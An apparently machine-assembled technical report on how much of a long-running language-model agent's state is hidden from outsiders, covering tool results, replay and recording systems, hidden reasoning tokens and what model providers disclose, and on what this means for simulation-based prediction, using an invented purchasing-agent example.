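# Hidden state in long-running language model agents, and how far an outside simulation drifts from the real episode

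## What an agent's episode consists of, and what a simulator would have to copy

A language model agent is a large language model together with a program that feeds it text, carries out the actions it writes down and returns the results. An episode is one complete run, from the first instruction to the last action, and may contain a handful of actions or hundreds. During the episode, the agent accumulates material such as files, search results, messages from other people and the model's own working notes. Each later action depends on that material, but an outside observer usually sees little of it. The agent's hidden state is the part of this material that the observer cannot see and that affects the next action.

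Hidden state limits how well anyone can predict an agent by running a copy of it. This matters in practice to auditors who test agents and to firms that bargain with them. It also matters for decision theory, the study of rational choice, because several of its central problems assume a predictor that can run the agent whose choice it forecasts.

### The agent loop

Language models read and write tokens, which Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. A token usually stands for a short word or a piece of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. Software then turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and repeats the calculation. The temperature, a setting of that software, governs how random the draw is.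 If token i has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a vocabulary has two tokens whose scores differ by 1, a model sampling at a temperature (T) of 1 picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 it picks that token 88% of the time, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches 0. Temperature 0 should therefore make a model deterministic, but in practice repeated runs still differ.

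A model's context is the text it reads before it produces a response. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, compares the context to a "working memory", as opposed to the much larger body of text on which the model trained. The context can hold up to a million tokens, depending on the model. Anthropic counts nearly everything towards this limit: standing instructions, messages, documents, tool definitions, tool results, and the model's own output, including any reasoning it writes before its visible answer.

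A model on its own only produces text, and it acts on the world through tool calls. Bolin describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the context to the model, which may answer with a structured request to run a command, such as one that prints a file. The program runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call, which Bolin notes can take hundreds of calls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 1.88 million tool calls over 60,000 coding episodes, or about 31 per episode.

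The same researchers write the trajectory, the ordered record of everything in an episode, as

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

Here C₁ is the initial context, G_k is the model's response at step k, R_k is the environment's reply to it (usually a tool result), and ⊕ means that one piece of text follows another. A step is one response and its reply, and K is the number of steps. Between steps the context grows by the rule C_{k+1} = C_k ⊕ G_k ⊕ R_k, so a file that the agent opened at step 3 is still part of the input at step 50. Bjarnason and colleagues restrict the formula to agents whose context only grows. Codex departs from that pattern by replacing the old input with a shorter stand-in when a conversation passes a length threshold.

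Even C₁ contains more than the user's request. In Codex, it starts with a system message (whose content OpenAI's server controls), the tool definitions, and model-specific instructions. It then includes a description of file and network permissions, any instructions the user has saved in configuration files, the current directory, and finally the user's request.

A little probability shows which parts of this an outsider can reproduce. The chance of a whole trajectory is a product over its steps:

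P(τ | C₁) = ∏_k M(G_k | C_k) · E(R_k | s_k, G_k)

M is the model's distribution over responses, E is the environment's distribution over replies, and s_k is the state of the outside world at step k, including what the database holds, what a website shows that day, and what a colleague has just written. Anyone with access to the same model can sample from M, but sampling from E requires the real environment or a substitute for it. M also gives the right distribution only when the model is given the right C_k.

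### What fixes the next action, and who can see it

To reproduce an agent's next action exactly, a simulator would need the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the software and hardware that serve the model, the full context, and the reasoning tokens, which are the text the model generates before its visible answer. The simulator would also need the outside environment, the random draws and, for many agents, the persistent memory, which is information saved outside the context for later reading. The table shows the usual access to each of these for a commercial agent. An external auditor generally starts with a customer's access and gets whatever else the developer and the user agree to share.

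| Component | User | External auditor | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, unless the developer publishes them | Seldom | Yes |
| Serving setup | No, unless the user runs the model | Seldom | Yes |
| Context | Most of it | Only with logs from the user or developer | Yes, while it keeps the logs |
| Reasoning tokens | Often a summary or nothing | Often a summary or nothing | Yes, while it keeps the logs |
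| Persistent memory | Often, if it sits in the user's own files | On request | Only what passes through its servers |
| Outside environment | The parts the user has access to | Usually a test copy | Only what the tools report back |
| Sampling randomness | No | No | Only if it records the draws |

Even when a model's weights are public, an outsider may not know how it was served. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two openly available models on their own machines but used another, Devstral-2, through its developer Mistral's hosted service. A customer of that service could download the weights and still not know how Mistral's servers had processed a given request.

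Even an agent's user cannot see the whole context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, an illustrated session with the coding agent Claude Code, begins with 4,200 tokens of core instructions that the user never sees. Codex users get the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus an encrypted block. Codex's requests are stateless, meaning that each one includes the whole conversation, with that block, and the server need not store anything between requests. A user who saved the last request would therefore have nearly everything needed to resume the episode from that point, but only OpenAI's servers could fully decode it.

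Developers can't see everything either. Under one arrangement that OpenAI offers customers, it keeps a decryption key but none of their data, so it has no record of an episode once the episode ends. Developers also see only the parts of a customer's warehouse database that tool calls pulled into the context. In this report, "insider" means someone, usually the developer, who has the logs, the weights and the raw reasoning. Even an insider may be unable to restore the environment the agent acted in.

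Outsiders could once reduce randomness by lowering the temperature, but some services are removing that option. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. TMS Software's *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* quotes Anthropic as saying that any non-default temperature on Sonnet 5 returns an error.

### Predictors that run the program

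In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which still has no agreed answer, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she forecast that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that the person would take both. Taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box can expect $990,000 and people who take both can expect $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents this as a clash between two standard principles, dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about, so it recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision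 theory also counts what the act is a sign of, so it recommends taking only the opaque box.

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes her prediction. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) allows for a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and compares the predictor and chooser to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can be fairly sure what the other will show. With a deterministic chooser and a perfect model, the prediction always matches the choice. An imperfect model or some randomness weakens the correlation but doesn't eliminate it.

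The comparison is a good one, but it assumes that both machines were given the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of a decision function having one output "on the same input". In Newcomb's problem, the input is just two boxes and a set of rules, and both parties know it. For an agent that has worked for hours, the input is the accumulated context, and a predictor with a perfect copy of the program may still be running it on a different input.

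In the formal model in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), the prediction depends on the chooser's decision theory and on background factors such as age, sex and education. The choice depends on these too, but also on the chooser's own model of the world, which does not enter the prediction directly. This omission does little harm there because Sjölander assumes that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct, so all followers of causal decision theory choose alike, as do all followers of evidential decision theory. For a language model agent, the nearest counterpart to the omitted term is the context, which varies from one episode to the next.

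Timing adds to the difficulty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, has the predictor examine a participant and fill the boxes before the participant enters a deliberation room with paper, pencil and ample time, free to reach a new conclusion. Neal also requires that nothing the participant knows should change the probability, given the choice made, that the prediction is correct. An agent that goes on calling tools after the forecast will often violate this requirement. It may read something at step 40 that the predictor had no way to foresee, and the text of that surprise is then in its context when it decides. (Statistical patterns can still support a modest rate of success; it is near-perfect prediction that, on Neal's argument, requires a simulation of the participant's thoughts.)

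In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to run an AI whose source code is available, and so learn what it will do in the actual game. They assume that the AI either cannot tell whether it is in a simulation or cannot react to being in one. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise requires a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from reality. This may be a mild requirement for a one-shot choice, but in a long episode it applies to every invented invoice and email, since any of them could reveal that the episode is simulated.

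### A purchasing agent, and three standards of success

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example. A manufacturer runs a purchasing agent on a publicly available model. A supplier offers it 10,000 valves at $42 each. The agent makes 60 tool calls to check stock levels, collect rival quotes, pull a credit report on the supplier, read the supplier's emails and open its own notes from last year's negotiation. Then it accepts or rejects the offer. The supplier wants to know the decision in advance, so it rents the same model and runs it on a purchasing task it wrote itself.

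Suppose the initial context takes 5,000 tokens, each response 300 and each tool result 1,200. When the model writes its 61st response, which accepts or rejects the supplier's offer, the context holds 5,000 + 60 × 1,500 = 95,000 tokens. The supplier wrote perhaps 2,000 of them, in its offer and its emails. The supplier therefore has the right function but only about 2% of the input, and it must guess the rest, including the budget in the manufacturer's instructions, the stock figures and the competing prices.

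Whether the supplier succeeds depends on what the simulation has to match. The strictest standard is a token match, where the simulated trajectory is identical to the real one. The supplier cannot meet this standard, and even the manufacturer, with every input on file, would generally fail. Researchers can measure how far a simulation gets by the position of the first token that differs.

An action match is a looser standard. The simulated agent must make the same tool calls with the same arguments in the same order, but the wording between them may vary. Applying the standard takes some judgement, since two agents that request the same rival quotes in a different order have arguably done the same thing. An auditor may care about this standard most. If the real agent forwards the supplier's confidential price to a competitor at step 35, a simulation that leaves out that step has missed what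 the auditor was looking for, even if it gets the final answer right.

A decision match compares only the final decision, accept or reject. A simulation can match the real agent's decision in each episode (a single-case match) or only its acceptance rate over many episodes (a statistical match). Suppose the agent accepts 70% of offers of a certain kind, and the simulation also accepts 70%, but independently of what the agent does in each episode. The rates are identical, but the individual decisions agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The supplier would do better by always guessing "accept", which is right in 70% of cases. A supplier that deals with thousands of such agents and wants to plan production may need only the rate. Newcomb's predictor needs a single-case match, because she has to decide whether to fill a box based on what one particular chooser will do.

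A simulation that matches the real episode's tokens also matches its actions, and one that matches the actions also matches the decision. The reverse doesn't hold, so the supplier can sometimes predict the decision correctly without matching the tokens or actions. If the manufacturer's instructions cap the price at $30, almost any history the supplier invents around that cap will end in a rejection, however little it resembles the real one. But if the cap is $45 and a rival has quoted $41.50, the decision may depend on one tool result that the supplier has never seen.

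## Tool results and retrieved documents, and why a recording of them stops working

The rival's quote of $41.50 enters the purchasing agent's context through a tool call. To compare prices, the model writes a structured request, such as {"tool": "search_quotes", "arguments": {"part": "V-200", "quantity": 10000}}. The program searches the manufacturer's quote database with those arguments and adds the reply, which includes the rival's price, to the context. If the model's next response is an email asking the supplier to match $41.50, the figure came from the database. Nobody could have worked it out from the model's weights or the manufacturer's instructions.

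A slightly different request can lead to a very different outcome. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the example of an agent that might either look up order A173 or escalate the case as a refund dispute. The two requests differ by a few tokens, which the model draws at random.

A simulated tool result has to reproduce some details exactly. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan et al., 2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, the prose and code in tool results tolerated heavy compression. Exact values such as file paths, identifiers and checksums did not, and changing one character in them can invalidate a later action. A simulator could therefore paraphrase a credit report without much harm, but a wrong digit in the quote number would make the agent's next lookup fail.

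Failed calls also add text to the context. When the image and video research agent in *OneSearch-VL* (2026) makes a malformed call or uses an invalid reference, it receives an error message in its context so that it can correct the mistake on a later turn. If the same call succeeds in a simulation, the simulated context lacks both the error and the correction.

Tool results and retrieved documents come from outside the model. *VerlTool* (2025), which presents a framework for training tool-using agents, explains that developers typically exclude tool results from the training update because the model being trained did not write them. For the same reason, the supplier can't get them by renting the model.

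### How much of the context comes from tools

In the invented purchasing episode, tool results take up 72,000 of the 95,000 tokens, or 76%. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in trajectories from real users of systems such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Tool results consistently took up the largest share of the accumulated context and kept growing as the agents worked.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two public collections of real sessions with Claude Code and Codex. One has 4,265 sessions averaging 99,000 tokens and 84 steps, and the other has 14,036 sessions averaging 140,000 tokens and 87 steps. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions come to about 12,800 tokens. If a 99,000-token session began with them, the other 87% of its text would have come from the user, the model and the tools together.

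Both collections contain only the sizes of tool results, with the contents redacted. Someone trying to rebuild one of these sessions might learn that a file read returned 3,000 tokens, but not what they were.

A simulator may not need all of that text. In their benchmark runs, Park and colleagues counted a line of tool output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, such as a path or a number. By that measure, agents used 27% of the tokens that tools returned and used nothing from 36% of the tool results. The unused text stayed in the context until the run ended.

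This helps a simulator less than it seems to, because nobody knows in advance which 27% will matter. The measure also misses uses that leave no trace in the agent's later text. The agent may never mention the supplier's credit report again if it contains no warnings, even though a warning could have ended the negotiation.

### Reading, writing and calls that depend on circumstances

Some tool calls only read data, such as those that list a directory, open a file or search a database. They return the same result as long as the underlying data stay the same. Such calls are common; in Park and colleagues' benchmark runs, agents spent about 43% of their turns listing directories or searching files.

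Other calls change something, such as when the purchasing agent creates a purchase request, sends an email or deletes a draft contract. The reply is often just "success", while the real effect is in a database or someone's inbox, and later reads may depend on that effect. Suppose the agent creates purchase request 881 at step 12 and opens it at step 20. If someone replays the recorded "success" at step 12 but runs step 20 against the real database, the reply will be that no such request exists.

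Some calls also return different replies depending on who makes them, when, and over what connection. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web task whose original run received a normal response from Wikipedia's programming interface. A later replay, after switching to live calls, received status code 429 ("too many requests"). The reply can also depend on the account. If the supplier sends the purchasing agent's exact query to a rival's website, it may see the prices for its own account rather than the manufacturer's.

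Even a date in the context can change a model's decision. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested a model that had to decide whether to allow a banking agent's proposed action on a referral offer, block it or send it for review. When the context contained a date after the offer had expired, the model blocked all 40 requests. Without a date, it allowed 20, sent 3 for review and gave no usable answer to the other 17. Adding the date also added a tool call to the context, so the date may not explain the whole difference.

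A call can belong to more than one of these groups. Opening an email is a read, but it may also mark the message as read and so change what a later search for unread mail returns.

### Four ways to run an episode again

The simplest method is a live rerun, which starts from the same initial context, uses the real tools, and lets everything after that vary. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs of a multi-agent system (several model-driven agents that divide up a task and pass messages) on web tasks and reran each three times with the same configuration and a temperature of 0. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed rerun. Part of this variation comes from the model and part from the web, and a live rerun cannot separate the two.

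A second method is replay from recorded replies. Web developers have long tested their programs this way, and *Good to Go* (2026) calls the technique "VCR-style cassette replay". When the program is an agent, the term covers two procedures. In a full replay, both the model's responses and the tools' replies come from the recording, so the run repeats exactly and shows nothing about what the agent would do in a new situation. The other procedure runs the model live and takes only the tool replies from the recording. A predictor would want this version, but it allows the agent to make a call that the recording doesn't contain.

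The name of a replay mode can obscure whether it reruns anything. *NovaFabric* (2026), which documents a recorder for agents, lists five replay modes, three of which only inspect the record. One of those three, called "exact", reports whether a run qualifies for exact replay. A run qualifies only if it has a fixed software environment and a seed (a number that fixes the random draws) on every call. Another mode, called "mocked", reruns the original command using model and tool results from the file. The documentation does not claim byte-exact replay of remote models, because hosted models change over time and repeating a prompt next month is a new experiment.

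A third approach is to build a copy of the environment and reset it before each run. The agent can then ask new questions and get real answers, and it can write to the database and read its own changes back. However, someone has to build the copy. The manufacturer could copy its own stock database fairly easily. It could not copy a rival's website and the pricing system behind it, or the supplier's sales staff.

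The last method replays the recording up to a chosen step and runs everything live after that. The agent reaches that step with the context it had in the real episode, and can then do something new. This method requires both a recording and a live or copied environment with working tools.

### When the agent asks a new question

Suppose the manufacturer recorded an episode in which the agent searched for quotes on 10,000 valves, found no rival price below $43, and accepted the supplier's offer of $42. The manufacturer now runs the model again with the recorded replies. This time the model considers splitting the order, so it searches for quotes on 5,000 valves. The recording has no reply to this search because the agent never made it the first time. The live database would have shown a small firm that can supply exactly 5,000 at $39.80, and the agent would probably have rejected the supplier's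 offer after seeing that price.

The software running the replay still has to do something. The table shows the main options and what each would mean in this case.

| Rule for an unmatched call | What the agent reads | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Nothing | The replay yields no decision |
| Give the reply recorded at the same position | Quotes for 10,000 valves, none below $43 | The agent accepts on the basis of a wrong answer |
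| Return an error | A message that the search failed | The agent retries, or assumes there are no other quotes |
| Make a live call | Today's quotes for 5,000 valves | The decision reflects today's prices |
| Have a model invent a reply | A plausible price | The decision depends on the invention |

SymTrace, the replay system that Luan and colleagues built, compares the position and content of each call with the record. It ends the replay at the first mismatch rather than searching ahead for another entry that might fit. The agent therefore never receives a false reply, but the user can be left with only part of the episode.

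The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) is more lenient. It stores each tool reply under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments (a short fingerprint computed from their text). By default, it makes a live call for any request that doesn't match the log and records the result in the new run's log. It stores each model response under a hash of the entire request, including all the messages. If an agent resends its whole context at every step, one changed word at step 3 would therefore leave every later model response unmatched. A recorded tool reply would still match whenever the agent made the same call.

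Matching on the arguments can also fail, because two calls with identical arguments may need different replies. If the agent checks the stock level, places an order and checks again, the second check should get a different reply from the first. Matching by position handles this case but fails when the agent makes its calls in a different order. Exact matching can also fail over trivial differences, such as "v-200" for "V-200". Looser matching avoids that problem, but if it treats 5,000 valves as 10,000, the agent gets the wrong prices.

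*Good to Go* uses a different method for tasks that repeat on a schedule. Its software turns parts of a recorded call into variables and fills them with current values on each run. This suits a daily report, in which the date changes and the plan stays the same. The method would help the purchasing agent only if someone had marked the quantity as a variable and the quote database were still available.

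Any of these rules may get the replay past the first unmatched call, but more unmatched calls usually follow. Once the agent has seen the $39.80 quote, it will look up the small firm's delivery times and credit rating. The recording contains neither, because the agent never considered that firm in the recorded episode.

How often a new run goes beyond a recording depends on the task. In one benchmark that Park and colleagues used, agents answer questions about a large collection of documents. On average, 42% of the agents' directory listings repeated one that another session of the same model and program had already made. Directory listings are likely to repeat because a collection has a limited number of directories. Free-text searches and questions to other people should repeat far less often.

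### How often an agent repeats its own path

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives better evidence on this point. It analyses 2,957 recorded runs of financial agents on two kinds of synthetic task. In one, the agent triaged alerts about suspicious transactions, using tools for checking sanctions lists, looking up customers and calculating risk scores. In the other, it dealt with errors in financial data, using tools for looking up reference values and past fixes, applying a repair or passing the case to a human. Seven models took part, and each attempted each of its cases either three or eight times.

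These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, dated October 2026. Khatchadourian left out a portfolio task because its totals and labels were inconsistent, and dropped several statistics from earlier presentations of the work. He ran no new experiments for this version.

The analysis compares repeated runs by their final decision, the set of tools they used and the order in which they used them. With one model on the data task, all repeated runs of a case reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. A replay that required the original order of calls would therefore have failed in most cases, even though the decision was usually the same. In one case involving a negative trade price, the runs recorded the same decision after different lookups and escalation calls. An auditor would want to know about the escalation calls because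 they pass work to a human.

In some of the compliance cases, the agent used the same tools in the same order but came to different decisions. Tool names alone don't show why, because the arguments or replies may have differed. High agreement can also be uninformative. Granite 3.3, one of the models, never called a tool in the compliance task, so its tool paths agreed 100% of the time.

*DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian's follow-up, also compares the inputs and results of each call, not only the tool names. Across 570 episodes, decisions agreed 94–95% of the time, while full tool paths agreed 45–52% of the time. One condition fell slightly short of its planned sample size, but the gap between the two agreement rates is too large for that to matter much.

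Both studies compare an agent with itself, and both support the earlier point that a decision match is easier to achieve than an action match. Even the manufacturer, running the same model with the same tools on the same case, could expect its second run to differ from the first about half the time on the stricter comparison. The 94–95% agreement should not be read as a forecast for long episodes, because Khatchadourian wrote the cases himself, the agents had only a few tools, and the decision was a choice among a few labels such as "investigate" and "escalate", so some of the agreement would arise by chance.

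### Replaying up to a chosen step

Luan and colleagues measured how much it helps to restore a run's real history before continuing it. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks and kept the 536 of 600 runs that failed. Human annotators marked where the first error that led to the failure appeared in each run. SymTrace replayed each run up to that point and continued live, with three attempts per run. For comparison, the researchers also restarted each task from the beginning three times.

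Restarts reproduced the same failure in 68.0% of attempts, and replays did so in 80.8%. The failure recurred in all three attempts in 41.4% of cases with restarts and 52.4% with replays. The replayed part always matched the record exactly, so the remaining variation came from the live part and from scoring errors. In one case, three replays with identical histories gave three different unsupported answers, with no further tool calls before answering.

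The benefit was larger when the replay covered more of the run. In 71% of cases the run failed so early that the replay covered only two or three recorded events, and there it beat a restart by 9.8 percentage points. The gain was 17.8 points with four to eight events and 25.7 with nine or more. Runs that fail late may also differ from runs that fail early in other ways, so the length of the history may not explain the whole increase. But it makes sense that replay helps more with late failures, because a restart has more chances to diverge from the original run before it reaches them.

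A language model judged whether two failures were the same. The researchers rechecked 72 of its verdicts and found five clear mistakes, all reproductions it had missed, so the true reproduction rates are probably a little higher than reported. The annotators also chose the switching point after seeing the whole run, which is a more serious limitation for prediction. A predictor would have to stop the recording before the decisive step without knowing which step that will be.

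Developers can use the same technique to test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A developer can then pick any of these points to run live with new code while the rest return their recorded outputs. In one example, a customer wants to trade about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent's tool treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's original request to the tool, runs the tool live, and checks whether a newly added limit blocks the sale.

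Chronicle gave the right verdict on all six incidents in the study, and its full replays came out identical in 20 repetitions. The study used fixed, simulated models in place of real ones, so these results show that the recording mechanism works but provide little evidence about how real models behave. All six agents also followed the same short pattern of a model call, a tool call and another model call.

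A further test shows how little a single recording covers. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and the replay tests caught 51 of them. No test built from the same recordings could have caught another 110, because the recorded input either never reached the altered code or led to the same decision despite the change. None of the undetected alterations would have let the recorded unsafe action through, but some might let through an unsafe action that wasn't recorded.

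Chronicle matches calls to recorded replies by their order, so the third call to a tool gets the third recorded reply. It raises an error if the number of calls to that tool changes, which would catch an extra quote search. This check alone would not catch a search for 5,000 valves in place of one for 10,000, and Chawla and Koul acknowledge that it can also miss calls made in a different order.

### Measuring how well a replay matches

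*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) assumes that a model may not repeat itself even when its context is exactly the same. The software restores the system prompt, tool descriptions and full message history at a given step, and reports the action-match rate, which is how often the model chooses the same action again. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed seed, repeated its actions exactly. The paper gives no match rate for hosted models, which is the figure an outsider would most need.

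The software's main purpose is to find out which step caused a bad outcome. It changes something at one step, runs the agent forward many times, and compares the spread of outcomes with the original. One of the possible changes is to replace a tool result. The manufacturer could take the real episode, change the rival's quote from $41.50 to $43, and run the agent forward 100 times. If the agent accepted the supplier's offer in 80 of those runs, compared with 30 when the quote stayed at $41.50, the quote would have mattered a great deal. (The numbers are invented.)

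Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to affect the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the last step where a redraw still makes a clear difference, and treats that as the point where the agent committed to the outcome. The method found the right step in an artificial three-step process where Shah had planted the cause. He has not yet shown that it works on real tools with side effects, which he leaves out of scope.

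For prediction, a result such as 30 acceptances in 100 is more informative than a single replayed decision, because it shows the manufacturer how settled the outcome was at that step. But producing it requires the full context, which the supplier doesn't have.

### What a recorder has to store, and what it can't bring back

A recorder that supports this kind of replay has to keep a lot. SymTrace stores the task, the initial state, the configuration and every model and tool call, along with the order of the calls and their dependencies. It saves the full prompt, model settings, tool descriptions and response for each model call, and the arguments and complete reply for each tool call. Chronicle saves the input and output of each call with the model version and sampling settings. Before saving anything, it removes secrets and fields that change from run to run. Removing secrets protects customers,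 but a live model that reads a censored field during a replay gets slightly different input from the original agent.

Comparing recordings with each other won't show whether they are complete. In a separate test with 48 runs, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from every repeated record, and the records still agreed perfectly. A check for the names of required tools flagged 24 of the runs but missed the other 24, where the deleted calls were optional. Comparing the records with a separate log of completed tool calls exposed all the deletions. Chronicle's recordings can also be incomplete, because a developer has to mark each call for recording. Any call the developer forgets will run live during a replay without a warning.

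All of these recorders have limits. Luan and colleagues guarantee the replayed part of a run only if the software behaves deterministically between calls and the recorder captures every outside input that affects the agent. Even then, replaying the reply to a write doesn't repeat the write, so the live part of the run can depend on that change only if the operator safely repeats the write or restores the service from a saved copy. Chronicle has trouble with any step that internally reads a clock or a database, and it doesn't capture tool calls that run in parallel.

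A saved copy of the manufacturer's database would provide the stock figures and stored quotes, but not a rival's website as it stood that afternoon or the price a sales manager would have offered if the agent had asked about 5,000 valves.

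## Reasoning that the outsider cannot read

The manufacturer's record of the purchasing episode could have large gaps even if it includes every tool reply. Before the agent searched for rival quotes, the model may have written several hundred words about whether the supplier's price was fair and what to check next. Those words would have entered the context and affected what the agent did afterwards. But the service that ran the model may have sent the manufacturer only a summary of them, or nothing readable.

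### What reasoning tokens are

A model generates its reasoning one token at a time, like any other output, before it writes a visible answer or tool call. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to this feature in Claude, describes the model restating the question, trying several approaches, abandoning those that fail and checking intermediate results. Many current models also reason between tool calls, so they can work through each result before acting on it.

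OpenAI says a response usually uses between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. These tokens take up space in the context, and OpenAI charges for them as output even though the customer never sees them. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer still pays but gets no answer.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in freedom-of-expression cases. Depending on the instructions, the model averaged 1,709 to 3,550 hidden reasoning tokens and 963 to 1,341 visible answer tokens per case, so 56% to 74% of its output was hidden.

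The earlier estimate of 95,000 tokens for the purchasing agent's context left out reasoning tokens. If the model wrote 500 of them before each of its 60 tool calls, and the service kept them all, the context would grow to 125,000 tokens. Nearly a quarter of it would be text that even the manufacturer couldn't read.

### What the customer gets back

Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own machines can read its reasoning in full. The large commercial services show less. OpenAI never returns the raw reasoning but provides a summary on request. Anthropic returns either a summary or an empty field, and no setting reveals the original. Google offers summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning.

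All three companies can also send the customer an encrypted block, which the customer returns with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's block contains the full reasoning, which Anthropic's server decrypts when it rebuilds the context. *Thought signatures* describes Google's block more loosely, as an encrypted representation of the model's internal thought process. OpenAI can also store the reasoning on its servers, in which case the customer only has to refer to the previous response.

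| Company | What the customer can read | Earlier reasoning between tool calls | Earlier reasoning after a new user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary on request | Stays if the customer returns it or OpenAI stores it | Stays by default in GPT-5.6; earlier models drop it by default |
| Anthropic | A summary or nothing, depending on model and setting | Stays; the customer must return it unchanged | Stays by default in newer models, including Opus 4.5 and later; older ones drop it |
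| Google | A summary on request | Stays; Gemini 3 rejects requests that leave it out | Stays if the customer returns it, which Google recommends but doesn't enforce |

Anthropic has disclosed less of its models' reasoning over time. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. Claude 5 and later models return no readable reasoning by default. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work, since Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse.

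Summaries of a model's reasoning are a poor substitute for the original text. When Raina and colleagues requested summaries from GPT-5.4, the summary was empty in 50% of cases under one set of instructions, 20% under another and 7% under a third, although the model had used thousands of reasoning tokens. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model doing the reasoning never receives it. A simulator that pastes the summary into the context would therefore give its copy of the agent something the real agent never read.

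Some Claude models also write short progress notes between tool calls, such as a line about what they have found and what they will do next. These notes are meant for the person watching the agent, but that person again sees a summary. The model gets the full note back at the next step.

The customer learns how many reasoning tokens each response used, because OpenAI and Google report the count. Concerned that a company could overstate this number, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, trained small models to estimate it from the question and the visible answer. In one test, the estimate was within 33% of the true length in 64% of cases. An outsider without the reported count can therefore roughly estimate how long a model reasoned. A count of 6,000 tokens before a routine stock check would suggest that the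 agent was weighing something difficult, but would not show what it was.

### When the reasoning stays in the context

The effect of these rules depends on what counts as a turn. For Anthropic and Google, a turn starts with a user's message and includes every tool call the agent makes until it gives its final answer. If the purchasing agent makes all 60 calls in response to a single instruction, the whole episode is one turn, and the reasoning from step 1 is still in the context at step 61.

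Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer interrupts after step 30 to say that delivery by March is essential. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the service would remove all the reasoning from the first 30 steps, and the agent would continue with only its visible messages, its tool calls and their results. With Claude Opus 5.5, the service would keep that reasoning. An outsider simulating step 31 would therefore have less to reconstruct with Haiku 4.5, because the model would no longer have its earlier reasoning either.

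The trend is towards keeping more of the model's reasoning. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described the service as discarding reasoning tokens between the steps of a conversation. Customers can also override the defaults at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell what an agent remembers just from knowing which model it uses.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, creates a similar problem. Anthropic writes this setting into the prompt, so a simulator that uses a different level also gives the model different input. With some OpenAI models, the customer can change the level partway through a conversation, but the responses still show the original one. A recorder that saves only the level shown in the responses would have the wrong level from that point on.

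An outsider who obtained the encrypted blocks might still be unable to use them. OpenAI removes a block if it comes from another organisation, a different model family or a more capable model than the one now in use. It describes these rules as a safeguard against distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's output. If the supplier obtained the manufacturer's entire log and sent it to the same OpenAI model, the model would still not receive the earlier reasoning. An auditor with its own account would have the same problem and would probably have to use the manufacturer's account. Anthropic ties blocks to an account for only four of its models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

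### How an unseen plan affects later actions

Suppose at step 12 the purchasing agent finds the rival's quote of $41.50 and looks up the rival's delivery times. The agent may be planning to use the quote to push the supplier's price down, or to switch to the rival. The logged tool call is the same either way, but the plan affects how the agent reads the supplier's next email.

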